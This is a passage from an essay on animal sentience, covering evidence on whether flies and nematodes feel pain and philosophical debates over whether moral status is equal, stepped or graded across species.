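The animal welfare scientists Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery have also pointed out that unconscious people meet all four of the criteria about the nervous system. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the criteria are meant to show whether a kind of animal *can* feel, and an unconscious person belongs to a kind that can. It is harder to explain away their other examples, such as rats that still protect themselves flexibly after surgeons cut off the upper parts of the brain.

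### Scoring an adult fly

In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues applied the criteria to six orders of insects. The order that contains flies and mosquitoes and the order that contains cockroaches and termites each met six criteria, more than any of the others. Adult flies met all four criteria about the nervous system, as well as those for trade-offs and learning. Cockroaches met the same criteria, except that they met the one for protecting injuries instead of the one for trade-offs.

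Flies fell short on protecting injuries and valuing painkillers, but they had not failed a test of either. Across all six orders, the only clearly negative result was on valuing painkillers, in the order that contains bees, wasps and ants.

Fruit flies have passed some fairly demanding tests of learning. In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed that they can link a visual cue to something that happens after the cue has gone. A distraction during the gap disrupted this learning, which suggests that the flies had to keep the cue in mind. Learning across the gap also used different neural mechanisms from learning without one. In similar experiments, mammals also learn to time their response, blinking just as a puff of air reaches the eye, but nobody has yet shown this in insects.

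The best-known insect trade-off comes from bumblebees. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes an experiment in which Matilda Gibbons and others let bees choose between feeders with sugar solution. Some feeders were at room temperature, but at the others a bee had to sit on an unpleasantly hot surface to drink.

When both kinds of feeder held equally sweet solution, the bees overwhelmingly chose the cool ones. When the solution at the hot feeders was much sweeter, most bees fed there despite the heat, and with smaller differences in sweetness they were more evenly split. A bee chooses where to land before it can feel the heat or taste the sugar, so the bees must have relied on what they had learned about the feeders. The pattern held in a follow-up test with no sugar in any of the feeders, although that test used only ten bees.

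Not every insect trade-off works like this. The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs gives the example of courting fruit flies. As courtship goes on, a dopamine signal builds up and increasingly suppresses the neurons that detect threats. A fly far into courtship barely registers danger, so if it keeps courting, it hasn't weighed the danger against the chance to mate. But even without its point for trade-offs, the fly would still have five, which is enough to count as strong evidence under the 2021 report's criteria.

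### Doubts about insect pain

Entomologists used to dismiss insect pain because of how insects behave after severe injuries. In 1984 Craig Eisemann and colleagues described a locust that went on feeding while a mantis ate it, and insects that walked on a crushed foot with as much force as before. They knew of no insect that protected an injured part of its body. The evidence that earned cockroaches their point for self-protection contradicts this last claim, but the other observations still need explaining.

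Birch suggests that clusters of nerve cells in an insect's thorax and abdomen may deal with injuries locally, while the brain deals with other things that feel good or bad. If so, an insect might suffer from heat but not from losing a leg. This is speculative, though researchers have since found nerve pathways in fruit fly larvae and cockroaches that respond to intense heat.

In *Do insects feel pain?* (2016), the biologist Shelley Adamo points out that robots show more human-like pain behaviour than insects do. Few people think those robots are in pain, so behaviour alone can't be enough evidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to insects, whose behaviour wasn't designed to imitate pain as a robot's can be, but it shows why half of the criteria concern the nervous system. Someone who doubts the evidence for insect pain can still take precautions with insects, as Adamo reports doing in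 her own laboratory.

Trade-offs may also be the wrong thing to look for. People usually look for them because they think pain and pleasure let an animal compare a burn with a meal on a single scale. The philosopher Simon Brown thinks pain may instead make such comparisons harder, by grabbing the animal's attention. People who have just stubbed a toe seem bad at weighing their options, and experiments show that pain makes people worse at tasks as simple as telling high tones from low ones. If he is right, a bee that calmly accepts heat in exchange for sugar at a consistent rate might not be in much pain.

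One possible reply is that pain supports a cruder kind of decision, in which the stronger feeling determines what the animal does. Brown and Birch consider this but don't claim to know it is true. They also concede that researchers don't seem to have tested whether people can make trade-offs just as well without conscious feeling. So the link between trade-offs and feeling is uncertain even in humans, who can report what they feel.

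### Scoring the worm

*C. elegans* also makes trade-offs. Researchers put a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose, both harmful to worms, between a worm and a source of diacetyl, which smells like food to it. The worm is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, if the barrier is weaker, or if it hasn't eaten for a few hours. This looks a lot like what the bees do, at least from the outside.

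*What if worms were sentient?* (Zalucki, Brown and Key, 2023) examines a similar case in which researchers have traced much of the circuit. When a worm with plenty of food meets dilute octanol, an odour that worms avoid, it stops quickly, backs up a little and goes forward again. A hungry worm takes longer to stop, then backs up further and leaves in a new direction.

Researchers have worked out roughly how this happens by destroying or activating particular neurons. Worms without a pair of sensory neurons called ASH ignore the octanol. If an experimenter switches ASH on with light, the worm retreats in the same way whether it is hungry or fed, so something else must account for the effect of hunger. Part of that effect comes from a type of neuron called AIB, which combines signals from ASH with signals from neurons that respond to food odours. Without AIB, hungry worms stop as quickly as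 fed ones.

Zalucki and colleagues conclude that two types of sensory neuron and three types of interneuron are necessary and sufficient for the trade-off. The circuit is clearly small, but their conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They acknowledge that no study has tested two of the three types of interneuron in this task, and that worms can still make long reversals without one of them.

They judge that the worm meets five of the eight criteria, which would put it in the same category as the fly if the confidence were high enough. Birch accepts only the first.

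| Criterion | Adult fly (Gibbons and colleagues) | Worm (Zalucki and colleagues) | Worm (Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Met | Met | Doubtful |
| 3. Pathways between them | Met | Not credited | Doubtful |
| 4. Effects of painkillers or the animal's own chemicals | Met | Met | Doubtful |
| 5. Trade-offs | Met | Met | Doubtful |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Confidence too low | Not credited | Doubtful |
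| 7. Learning about harm | Met | Met | Doubtful |
| 8. Valuing painkillers | Confidence too low | Not credited | Doubtful |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 1 |

A score of one seems too low. The second criterion asks for brain regions that combine information from different senses, and Birch himself says that the ring of about 185 neurons in the worm's head does this. Morphine changes how long worms take to react to heat, and the effect depends on the dose, which is evidence for the fourth criterion. But some of the more impressive evidence of worm learning is about finding food, while the seventh criterion is about harm. A score of three or four looks defensible and would count as substantial evidence.

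Careful readers give this animal scores from one to five because they disagree about what the criteria mean, even though biologists have a nearly complete wiring diagram of its nervous system and decades of experimental results. For most animals, the score is uncertain because nobody has done the experiments.

### Whether the worm discredits the test

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued in 2020 that the criteria are flawed, using worms as her example. She assumes that worms aren't conscious. Because they have nociceptors, learn by association and make trade-offs, she concludes that an animal can do all this without feeling anything. Kristin Andrews, also a philosopher, replied in 2024 that nobody has shown that worms are unconscious. She thinks that if a trait is evidence of feeling in a crab, we can't dismiss it in a worm just because we had already decided that worms don't feel. She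 counts four criteria, not including trade-offs, that worms clearly meet.

Irvine's conclusion is too strong even if she is right about worms, because a test can give some false positives and still be useful. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that 90 percent of the animals that can feel make trade-offs, and only 30 percent of those that can't feel do. Finding that an animal makes trade-offs would then triple the odds that it feels. Someone who is unsure about worms should respond to the worm's result by taking worm sentience a bit more seriously and trusting the test a bit less. The balance between the two depends on how confident they already were that worms feel nothing, and Irvine and Andrews disagree about how confident to be.

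Brown and Birch think the way to make progress is to study how an animal makes the trade-off. In the barrier experiment, one pair of neurons detects the fructose and another detects the diacetyl. Their signals meet in neurons further along, which in effect add up the signals for advancing and retreating. When the worm is well fed, a feedback loop strengthens the danger signal. Hunger suppresses this loop, which weakens the danger signal, so a hungry worm crosses. The worm doesn't need to represent the food on the other side to do this, and in some cases only three neurons are involved.

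Many other mechanisms could produce a trade-off. An animal might consciously deliberate, its feelings might compete until the strongest wins, or a single feeling might take over its attention. It might also act out of a habit acquired through past pleasures and pains. All of these involve sentience at some stage.

But an animal could also acquire the habit through a reward signal that it doesn't feel, or one unconscious state could suppress another, as seems to happen in the worm. Sometimes evolution has also produced a fixed rule that gives good results on average without the animal comparing anything. Certain wasps that lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids appear to follow such a rule, in which their chance of leaving one patch of hosts for another depends on how many hosts they have met.

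Brown and Birch think a trade-off is better evidence of sentience if the animal draws on memory or several senses, represents the things it is choosing between, and chooses in a way that interacts with attention. A hermit crab will put up with a stronger electric shock before leaving its shell if the shell is good or if the crab can smell a predator. It has to judge the shell's quality from several properties, including size, weight and fit. Bees choose feeders from memory. Brown and Birch think that rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees show some of the relevant features, and that nematodes show none.

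They also suggest a way to test whether pain holds a bee's attention while it lasts. If it does, a bee already sitting on the hot surface might need more sugar to stay there than to choose that feeder from memory.

This is a better standard than counting every trade-off, but the original criterion required only weighing that leads to flexible decisions, and it is suspicious to tighten a test after it gives an unwelcome result. Brown and Birch can reply that the same reasoning always excluded reflexes. It is harder to explain why feeling should require representation, since a worm could find fructose unpleasant without having any idea that there is a barrier or that food lies beyond it. Worms may also turn out to meet the stricter standard, since they can learn the way to food in a T-shaped maze and still follow it after the food cues are gone.

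Brembs, replying to Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), worries more generally that every behaviour on the list could be discounted as neuroscience advances. The worm seemed to weigh hunger against danger, but its behaviour stopped counting as evidence of feeling once biologists found the circuit. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a neural explanation leaves no room for feeling, because human pain presumably has a neural explanation too. Zalucki and colleagues come close to that view when they question what subjective experience adds once we know the circuit.

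Brown and Birch don't hold that view, since they care about the kind of mechanism involved. The comparison is still a little unfair to the worm. We know its mechanism in detail and can see that it is simple, while nobody knows how bees choose between feeders, so bees get the benefit of the doubt.

Zalucki and colleagues have another argument against counting the worm's trade-off. They compare its circuit to the one behind the stretch reflex in the mammalian spinal cord, which also passes signals through layers of interneurons, and say that a spinal cord on its own feels nothing. As support, they cite a tetraplegic patient who had feelings of body position when researchers stimulated the cortex directly. Most people would agree that an isolated cord feels nothing, but the patient's case shows only that the brain can produce such feelings without the cord. And even if the five types of neuron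 in the worm's circuit resemble a reflex, the argument doesn't cover the worm's nearly 300 other neurons.

### Animals that nobody has tested

An animal that failed a test gets the same score as one that nobody has tested. Fleas and scorpionflies, for example, would get very low confidence for nociceptors because nobody has studied whether they have them. Yet they are the closest living relatives of flies, and every insect that biologists have examined has at least some of the genes for the channels that nociceptors use to detect harm. The only reasonable conclusion from their low score is that someone should study them.

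Grading a whole order can also make the score too high for some of its species. Most of the evidence about the order that contains bees comes from fairly large, social bees and wasps, but most species in that order are tiny, solitary, parasitic wasps. A bee's skill with feeders is weak evidence of what an insect with a few thousand neurons can do.

To improve the criteria, their defenders have proposed counting a well-conducted negative result against an animal, instead of treating it like missing evidence. They also suggest using evidence from an animal's evolutionary relatives, so that fleas get some credit for what we know about flies. Finally, they would give some criteria more weight than others. For example, valuing painkillers might be worth two points and each of the other criteria one, with weak evidence earning only a quarter of the points.

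Under that scheme, a fly with solid evidence for its six criteria would score 6 out of 9. A worm with solid evidence for nociceptors and weak evidence for the other four criteria that Zalucki and colleagues credit it with would score 2. The exact weights are arbitrary, but writing them down lets people see whether their disagreement would change the verdict.

One defence of requiring only five of the eight criteria draws on the United States' decision in 1970 to extend its Animal Welfare Act to birds. Birds would have met only three of the criteria with high confidence, judging by the studies available in 1969, which were mostly about pigeons. If that decision was right, requiring five can hardly be too lax.

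The obvious objection is that people had other reasons to think that birds feel. Those who defend the threshold correctly answer that many people in 1970 thought of birds as automata, but we can still think they should have known better. The law also excluded birds on farms and in research, so the protection was fairly cheap. It makes sense to require less evidence for a cheap precaution than for an expensive one, so we can't learn from the bird case how much evidence would justify rules that cost farmers a lot.

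### Candidates and investigation priorities

Birch decides which animals are sentience candidates by judging the evidence as a whole, rather than by using a fixed score. He accepts that this is partly a value judgement. It also lets him use evidence that the eight criteria leave out.

Some of that evidence is about something like mood. Researchers teach an animal that one colour means reward and another means punishment, then show it a colour in between. Stressed animals are less likely to respond to that colour as if it meant reward. Many scientists treat this as a sign of mood in mammals and birds, and experimenters have found the same pattern in bees and fruit flies. Honeybees searching a maze with many arms also avoid the arms they have already visited, which suggests that they have working memory.

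Birch thinks this is enough to make bees and fruit flies candidates, but there are about a million known species of insect, and hardly any have been tested this way. To include the rest, he relies on the central complex, the brain region that Barron and Klein compare to the vertebrate midbrain. All adult insects have one, and its structure has changed very little over 500 million years. We already treat all fish as candidates based on a shared midbrain and experiments on a few species, and he thinks it would be a double standard not to do the same for insects. Someone who doubts that the midbrain is enough for feeling could also appeal to consistency, but to argue for excluding some fish. Birch admits this, and says that another panel of experts could reasonably limit the category to bees and fruit flies for now.

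Animals that might still qualify after more research are investigation priorities, provided that people affect them in ways that would call for precautions if they could feel. Birch puts nematodes in this category because he finds no good evidence that they represent and compare their options. He doesn't think the idea that they are sentient is absurd, and he would reclassify them if they clearly met many of the criteria.

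Most of the learning we know about in snails and slugs is too simple to help us judge their moral status. A sea slug will bite more often if biting brings a reward, but a cluster of its nerve cells can learn to do the equivalent after researchers remove it from the slug, and even a single neuron can show a version of this learning. Nobody has systematically looked for more sophisticated learning in these animals.

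In one experiment, jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* looked over two walkways towards their prey and reliably took the one without a gap, even when it was longer. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson think the spiders plan their route, but Louise Barrett thinks they could choose it by following a few simple rules, such as turning back whenever a horizontal line breaks off and then walking in the direction they looked at most. Her rules don't explain why *Portia* takes the shorter of two unbroken paths, but a slightly more complicated set might. In another experiment, Cross and Jackson hid the prey for 90 seconds and sometimes swapped it for a different kind. The spiders were much less likely to attack after a swap, so they seem to have remembered what had been there. Birch finds this evidence suggestive, but too limited to show which precautions would protect a spider.

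Insect larvae are a priority because the central complex develops gradually. A fruit fly larva in its last stage has only an immature central complex, and other insects go through different numbers of stages, so it is hard to generalise from flies. Older larvae are more likely to be sentient, but nobody can say at what age sentience becomes a realistic possibility.

This matters because farms often kill insects as larvae. Birch thinks companies that want to farm insects should have to pay for the research. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez, 2026) reports that most experiments relevant to pain still use a few laboratory species such as fruit flies, and that there is little data on the black soldier flies and mealworms that farms raise.

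## Whether status is equal, stepped or sliding

Suppose that flies can feel pain, and that someone gives a fly and a dog the same electric shock. Most people would say it is worse to shock the dog. They might think the shock hurts the dog more, since a dog may feel it more intensely, remember it afterwards and dread the next one. Or they might think that a dog's pain matters more than a fly's even when both animals hurt equally. Someone can accept that flies have smaller interests than dogs and still deny that a fly's interest counts for less than a dog's equal interest, though people often confuse the two claims.

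### Two models of degrees

The philosopher David DeGrazia distinguished two models of moral status in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree* (2008). Allegri explains in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* (2021) that the "unequal interests" model gives everyone's comparable interests the same weight but allows that some beings have more at stake than others. The "unequal consideration" model gives the same interest more weight in some beings than in others.

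On the unequal interests model, how bad it is to shock an animal depends on how much the shock hurts it. If the dog suffers ten times as much as the fly, shocking the dog is ten times as bad. But if we turned up the fly's shock until both animals suffered equally, shocking the fly would be as bad as shocking the dog.

The unequal consideration model comes in two versions, which differ on the stronger shock. In the sliding-scale version, status rises with mental complexity, so shocking the dog would still be worse. In the two-tier version, persons (rational, self-aware beings) have full status, and all other sentient beings share a lower one. If neither flies nor dogs are persons, equal pains in a fly and a dog count equally, but less than the same pain in a person.

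DeGrazia thinks that even on the unequal interests model, we can say that persons have higher status because they so often have more at stake. In *Response* (1991), DeGrazia had warned that without differences in status, there would be no more reason to save a person from a sinking lifeboat than to save a trout. But anyone who thinks the person loses more by drowning already has more reason to save the person. Elizabeth Harman therefore sees no need for degrees of status. John Rossi, whose argument *Misadventures of Sentience* discusses, goes further and says that we must give up either equal consideration or unequal status.

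Much of this is a dispute about the word "status". The important question for the fly is whether its pain counts as much as an equal pain in a dog or a person. On a graded-status view, in the sense used here, it counts less.

### Equal, graded and reserved for persons

Peter Singer holds the equal-status view, which covers any creature that can feel. On his principle of equal consideration, if a pig and a human have exactly similar interests at stake, those interests weigh the same, regardless of which of them is cleverer. The view doesn't imply that a fly's life is worth as much as a person's, because their interests in living may be very different.

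Shelly Kagan defends graded status in his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, more or less*. According to Sebo's (2019) review, Kagan holds that a being counts morally if it can feel pleasure and pain, or if it can set and pursue goals. On his view, how much it counts depends mainly on how great its capacities for well-being and agency are. Kagan considers a simple formula that multiplies a being's well-being by its status, so the same relief from pain adds more value to the world when a being of higher status receives it.

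In practice, Kagan wants only a few levels of moral status. Persons are at the top, followed by animals such as dogs, monkeys and whales, then chickens, rabbits and mice, and finally fish and perhaps insects. He considers the way people treat animals a moral atrocity on either view, and he doesn't offer the hierarchy as an excuse for it.

Other philosophers give persons special protection. Jeff McMahan places persons under a "morality of respect", which makes it wrong to sacrifice one of them merely because others would gain more. A separate "morality of interests" covers all sentient beings. In the chapter *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Joseph Millum similarly add rights for persons, but they insist that comparable interests count equally whoever has them.

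According to the chapter, people have these rights because they understand their lives as a kind of story, with plans that take years. A country might conscript a retired rower, who has just become a father, to train far from home for the Olympics. Even if the public would enjoy the medals more than he would suffer, he would have a right to refuse, because the training would wreck the family life he has planned. An animal that lives from moment to moment has no such plans, so *Moral Status* allows us to impose a smaller loss on it for the sake of a greater gain to another. On this view, a fly's pain could count as much as an equal pain of yours, but the fly has no right against being harmed for another's greater benefit.

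Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, explains why such views are hard to place on a single scale. One being can have a higher status than another because we have stronger reasons to protect its interests, or because more of its interests and rights count.

Kagan objects to reserving rights for persons, because the capacities that might support rights, such as agency and autonomy, come in degrees, and many animals have them to some extent. He would rather give animals weaker rights than people have, which a smaller benefit could override. Killing a fish to save a human could then be permissible, whereas he thinks it would be wrong if the fish had rights as strong as ours.

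The *Tattvartha Sutra*, a classical Jain text, ranks living things in steps by how many senses they have. Plants have only touch, worms also have taste, ants add smell, bees add sight, and humans and other large animals add hearing. Lay Jains traditionally vow not to deliberately harm anything with two or more senses, while monks and nuns try to spare one-sensed beings as well. A being's step affects how grave it is to harm it, but not the worth of its soul, since Jains hold that every living thing has a soul of the same basic nature.

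Modern biology doesn't support the scheme's ranking of simple animals. *C. elegans* follows smells, so it has at least one more sense than the scheme allows a worm. Fruit flies hear each other's courtship songs, which would put them on the top step with dogs and people. Any ranking based on a list of abilities could likewise place an animal with a very small nervous system near the top.

| View | Equal pain in a fly and a dog | Equal pain in a dog and a person |
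|---|---|---|
| Equal status (Singer) | Counts equally | Counts equally |
| Equal weight, with rights for persons (*Moral Status*) | Counts equally | Counts equally, but the person also has rights |
| Two-tier unequal consideration | Counts equally | The person's counts for more |
| Sliding scale | The dog's counts for more | The person's counts for more |
| A few levels (Kagan) | The dog's counts for more | The person's counts for more |

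### Whether to trust the intuition

Most people feel that humans matter more than mice. Kagan tries to isolate this intuition with a case in which a person and a mouse have toothaches of equal intensity and duration, and there is only enough painkiller for one. He is strongly inclined to help the person.

Kagan admits that the interests in this example are hard to keep equal. The person may remember the toothache for years, while the mouse may forget it as soon as it ends. So someone who would help the person may simply think the person has more to lose. To test the graded view, we would have to imagine a mouse that suffers just as much in total, and it isn't clear that people can do this when they judge the case.

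There are also reasons to distrust the intuition. *Moral Status* points out that humans have a stake in the judgment, because a low status for animals is convenient for those who eat them or experiment on them. People also tend to undervalue those who seem different from them, and animals can't publicly object. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people partly favour humans simply for being human, regardless of differences in intelligence or capacity to suffer, and that this attitude correlates with racism and sexism.

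One could try to correct for the bias by raising all our estimates of animals' status, but Sebo replies that our sense of how far to raise them comes from the same biased intuitions. He would give more weight to general principles, and thinks that the gap in status between a human and a fish would then disappear.

These criticisms weaken the intuition as evidence, but they don't show that all sentient beings have equal status, because a belief that comes from bias or self-interest can still be true. Self-interest also explains the belief that humans outrank mice better than the belief that dogs outrank flies, since most people gain little from the second ranking. A bias towards animals that resemble us could still explain that ranking.

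### What equality would demand

If every insect that can feel has the same status as a person, it may seem that we would have to spend our lives looking after insects. Kagan develops a general form of this worry. In *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, Ouyang (2024) considers it Kagan's strongest argument for graded status.

Many people think the distribution of well-being matters as well as the total. They may want to reduce inequality, for instance, or give priority to whoever is worst off. Suppose a typical person's well-being is 100 and a typical mouse's is 5. If the two have equal status, these principles imply that we should direct most of our resources to mice, even when the mice are doing as well as mice can. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that mice must have weaker claims. The argument would apply even more strongly to flies, whose well-being is presumably lower still.

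Someone who believes in equal status could avoid this result by giving up the distributive principles and simply adding up well-being. Kagan thinks this gives up too much. Ouyang instead questions whether the result is absurd. An emperor in ancient China would have thought it outlandish that he should give most of his wealth to ordinary people, and we now think his power distorted his judgement. Humans have far more power over animals than an emperor had over his subjects, and animals can't revolt. Ouyang concludes that our shock at the idea of redistributing to animals is poor evidence against it, but concedes that this doesn't prove we should do it.

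Brouwer and van der Deijl argue that we don't know how to raise the well-being of many animals effectively, so we needn't reorganise society to try. Ouyang mentions this reply without accepting it. The reply seems stronger for insects than for mice, because hardly anyone can say what would make a wild fly's life go better.

*Moral Status* uses insects to argue against the idea that all sentient beings have rights. If a mosquito had a right to life, we would have to agonise before swatting it and urgently find out whether our daily activities violate the rights of vast numbers of insects. The chapter argues that equal consideration without rights avoids this, because even if insects can feel, they probably can't suffer greatly, and death is at most a trivial harm to them. On this view, we should avoid harming insects gratuitously, but we needn't go to great lengths to avoid all harm to them.

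That answer is reasonable for one mosquito, but small interests add up. If ten trillion insects each had interests a millionth as large as a person's, together they would have as much at stake as ten million people. Grading their status doesn't remove the problem. If we discounted their interests by a further factor of a thousand, they would still count for as much as ten thousand people, and there could be far more than ten trillion insects.

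The demand is limited because morality can require only so much of anyone. *Moral Status* holds that there is more need in the world than people can be expected to meet, so they may choose which good causes to support. This permission works the same way whether status is equal or graded, and it concerns only the duty to help. Refraining from crushing ants for fun requires almost no sacrifice, so the demandingness argument gives no reason to think that crushing them for fun is permissible.

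### Counting a capacity twice

Kagan's theory seems to count the same fact about an animal twice. Suppose a dog can feel ten times as much pleasure or pain as a fly. When each animal suffers as badly as it can, the dog suffers ten times as much. But on Kagan's view, a greater capacity for well-being also raises a being's status. If the dog's status is also ten times the fly's, its worst suffering counts a hundred times as much as the fly's.

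The philosopher Nicolas Delon calls this a "double-counting hierarchy" in an online comment. Sebo makes a similar objection. He says we may favour a human who has more well-being at stake than a mouse, but shouldn't also give that well-being extra weight. The overlap extends beyond Kagan's view. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* gives a single list of traits, including self-awareness, intelligence and the intensity of experiences, that most plausible theories would draw from to explain differences in both capacity for welfare and moral status.

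Kagan could answer that a capacity may affect both how much a being can gain or lose and how valuable the being is. In his toothache case, he tries to hold the gain fixed and vary only the being's value. This is coherent, but it requires a separate reason to think that a being's value affects how bad its pain is.

*Moral Status* argues that nobody has explained why greater mental abilities should give a being higher moral status. Sentience matters because a being without it can't suffer, and a person's plans affect how much they lose by dying. But if a person and a cat are in the same amount of pain, it is hard to see why the person's ability to do algebra or tell their life story should make their pain matter more. I think the assumption that it does is too common in everyday ethics to dismiss without argument, yet the examples that appear to support it usually involve some difference in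 what is at stake.

### Humans with severe impairments, and beings above us

If higher mental capacities raise moral status, humans who lack them have a lower status. *Moral Status* gives the example of Fred, who has a severe cognitive disability and will never have the self-understanding of a person. If a cat's pain counts for less than a typical adult's because the cat has a simpler mind, then Fred's pain seems to count for less too. The same problem arises for infants and people with advanced dementia.

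Kagan replies that what a being could have been also matters. Suppose a car accident ten years ago left Tom severely impaired. He could have avoided the accident, so Kagan calls him a "modal person" and gives him a higher status than an animal with the same abilities. A baby similarly has a higher status because it can become a person later.

One objection is that potential would also give embryos a high status. Kagan replies that potential only raises the status of a being that already has some, and an embryo that can't yet feel or pursue goals has none. It is harder to explain why Tom's pain should matter more because of a life he might have had. The boost is also only partial, so Tom may still count for less than other adults, which Kagan accepts.

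Mary Anne Warren suggests that Fred's relationships with people who love and protect him can raise his status. But then he would lose that status in a society where nobody cared about him, which is where he would need it most.

On the equal-status view, Fred's pain counts as much as anyone's. But a view that reserves rights for persons has to explain why he has rights, even if it gives everyone's interests equal weight. *Moral Status* therefore needs further reasons for extending rights to human beings who aren't persons, and it has to show that those reasons don't apply equally to animals with similar minds.

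If status comes in degrees, some beings could also have a higher status than ours. Genetically enhanced people, for example, might be able to learn a dozen languages, spot every fallacy and almost never act against their better judgement. If our reasoning makes us count for more than dogs, theirs might make them count for more than us. Kagan accepts this too, and adds that such beings would still have strong duties towards us.

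Many people dislike the implication that others could have a higher status than we do, but this dislike may be self-serving. The fact that a lower status would be bad for us isn't evidence that we wouldn't have it. Equal status might not protect us much anyway, because enhanced people could have more and stronger interests than we do, which would outweigh ours in most conflicts even without counting for extra.

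### The arbitrariness problem

Anyone who holds that moral status comes in steps has to say where the steps are. Suppose a being needs at least 5 units of some capacity to have the higher status. A being with 4.9 units then has the lower status, although it is almost exactly like a being with 5. The 2025 paper *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that this problem arises even when everyone agrees about which capacity matters, because nobody can give a principled reason for putting the line at 5.

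The usual reply is that the threshold is merely vague. Similarly, almost everyone agrees that 3-year-olds are too young to vote and 30-year-olds are old enough, even if any exact voting age between 16 and 21 is somewhat arbitrary. Where moral status is unclear, we could take precautions.

The paper objects that the unclear zone has edges of its own, so a being just inside it gets the benefit of the doubt while an almost identical being just outside doesn't. A defender of vagueness could answer that these edges are blurred too. But that doesn't address the paper's other objection, that too much depends on the line for it to be vague. We can accept a vague rule that children may play outside until dark, but it is much harder to accept a vague line between beings we may sacrifice and beings we must not.

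McMahan, who calls the gap in status between persons and others a chasm, responds by giving an intermediate status to beings that it would be arbitrary to describe as either having or lacking autonomy. This changes the theory itself rather than treating their status as unknown. It makes the drop in status less sudden but creates two new boundaries, one on each side of the intermediate group.

Another way to avoid arbitrariness is to base status on something that a being either has or lacks, just as water is either frozen or not even though temperature comes in degrees. But physics explains why water freezes at a particular temperature, and nothing similar explains why a particular amount of reasoning should produce a higher status. Schools can set a pass mark by convention, but if societies set moral status this way, their conventions could just reflect their prejudices.

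Even the requirements for being alive are unclear. The biocentrist Paul Taylor includes reproduction and adaptation in his account of what makes something a living centre of its own good. He would have to explain why something that meets all but one of his requirements should be left out.

Kagan suggests that *any* amount of autonomy gives a being some rights, and that more autonomy gives it stronger ones. This avoids choosing a minimum amount, though it may still be unclear which mental abilities are enough for a trace of autonomy. A defender of the view must also decide whether status keeps rising with autonomy beyond that point. If it doesn't, a creature imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, which makes three choices in its life, one per decade, each time deciding to have lunch, has the same status as any autonomous person. If it does, some people have a higher status than others.

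*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that we should keep thresholds, admit that they are arbitrary, and make the steps in status smaller. In its example, a scale has a threshold at 5, and a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and a typical adult 10. On this view, the child's interests may count somewhat more than the dolphin's, perhaps twice as much, but not vastly more, because there is no good reason to put the threshold at 5 rather than at 4 or 7. Large differences in status are acceptable only between beings that are far apart on the scale.

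This is awkward for anyone who thinks that all persons are equal and far above every animal. If the child is only slightly above the dolphin, and the adult is equal to the child, then the adult is also only slightly above the dolphin. We could put the adult far above the dolphin only by putting the adult far above the child. The paper keeps the claim that persons are equal and gives up the claim that they are far above every animal.

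A defender of human superiority could deny that dolphins and young children are so close together, and say that the large step in status falls in an empty gap between humans and other animals. But our extinct relatives presumably once filled some of that gap, and it would be odd if persons had a much higher status than all other animals only because those relatives died out. The argument gives less support for the moral status of the fly, which could be so far below the threshold that its interests count for very little.

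### Sliding scales and equal persons

A pure sliding scale avoids large steps in status, but it ranks people. If a monkey counts for more than a turtle because it has a more complex mind, then a person with an excellent memory should count for slightly more than a person with a poor one. *Moral Status* argues that the two-tier view tends towards the same kind of ranking. If greater capacities raise persons above dogs, its defenders must explain why they don't also raise dogs above mice, and some people above others.

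Steps can prevent this, because everyone on the same step has equal status. Timmer points out that this can apply to lower steps too. All flies could have the same low status, for example, even if some have slightly more complex brains. Nobody would then have to decide whether female desert bees matter more than males because they have more brain cells.

Kagan favours having few steps because humans can't reliably recognise or act on tiny differences in status. He calls this approach "practical realism". On his preferred version, the simple system is the literal truth about moral status, not just a useful approximation to a finer one, so ordinary adults really are equal.

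Ouyang replies with a story about an alien who can distinguish 100,000 levels. A doctor can save only one of two men, Peter and Luka. Luka's remaining life contains slightly more value, 1.05 units against Peter's 1. By human standards the men have equal status, so the doctor should save Luka. But the alien detects that Peter's mental capacities are slightly greater and gives him a status of 1.1. Peter's life then scores 1 × 1.1 = 1.1, more than Luka's 1.05, so the doctor should save Peter. If practical realism makes both the human and alien systems literally true, the doctor gets contradictory instructions.

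Someone who thinks moral rules are just the rules that work best for a community could accept that humans and aliens have different rules. But human equality would still depend on our limited ability to tell minds apart, and people might lose their equal status if that ability improved. This fits badly with the idea that a being matters for its own sake, because Peter and Luka's status would change without any change in either of them.

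### The lowest threshold

In 2023 the bioethicist David Wendler rejected the assumption behind all these rankings, that some properties raise a being's moral status. If he is right, there are no higher levels of moral status, but there is still a line between having it and lacking it. For a worm or a fly, the most important question is which side of that line it falls on.

On the equal-status view, the line between feeling and not feeling can look like the largest step in status, because a worm that barely feels anything would have the same status as a human being, while an almost identical worm that feels nothing would have none. Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, doubts that sentience can support equal standing for all sentient animals if we treat it as undifferentiated.

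The line may be less arbitrary for consciousness than for autonomy. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* allows that something as basic as consciousness might "click" into place when its parts come together in the right way. If so, there would be a real difference between the two worms.

Even if feeling has no sudden start, equal status needn't produce a large jump in what we owe. A worm that barely feels has only a tiny interest in avoiding its faint discomfort. Giving that interest full weight still gives us only a tiny reason to spare the worm, so our reasons can grow smoothly from nothing as animals become able to feel more. But a right to life can't start small if it is equally strong for everyone who has it. A worm that began to feel would get the whole right at once, so equal weight for interests is much easier to defend than equal rights for every creature that feels.

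## Turning complexity into a weight

We can give equal interests equal weight and still not know how large a fly's interests are. A fly's worst pain might be as bad as a person's, or a millionth as bad. Anyone who compares harms to different species needs an estimate, so several researchers have tried to give each animal a *moral weight*, a number for how much its welfare counts relative to a human's. Many of them start from brain size.

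### Why a larger brain might count for more

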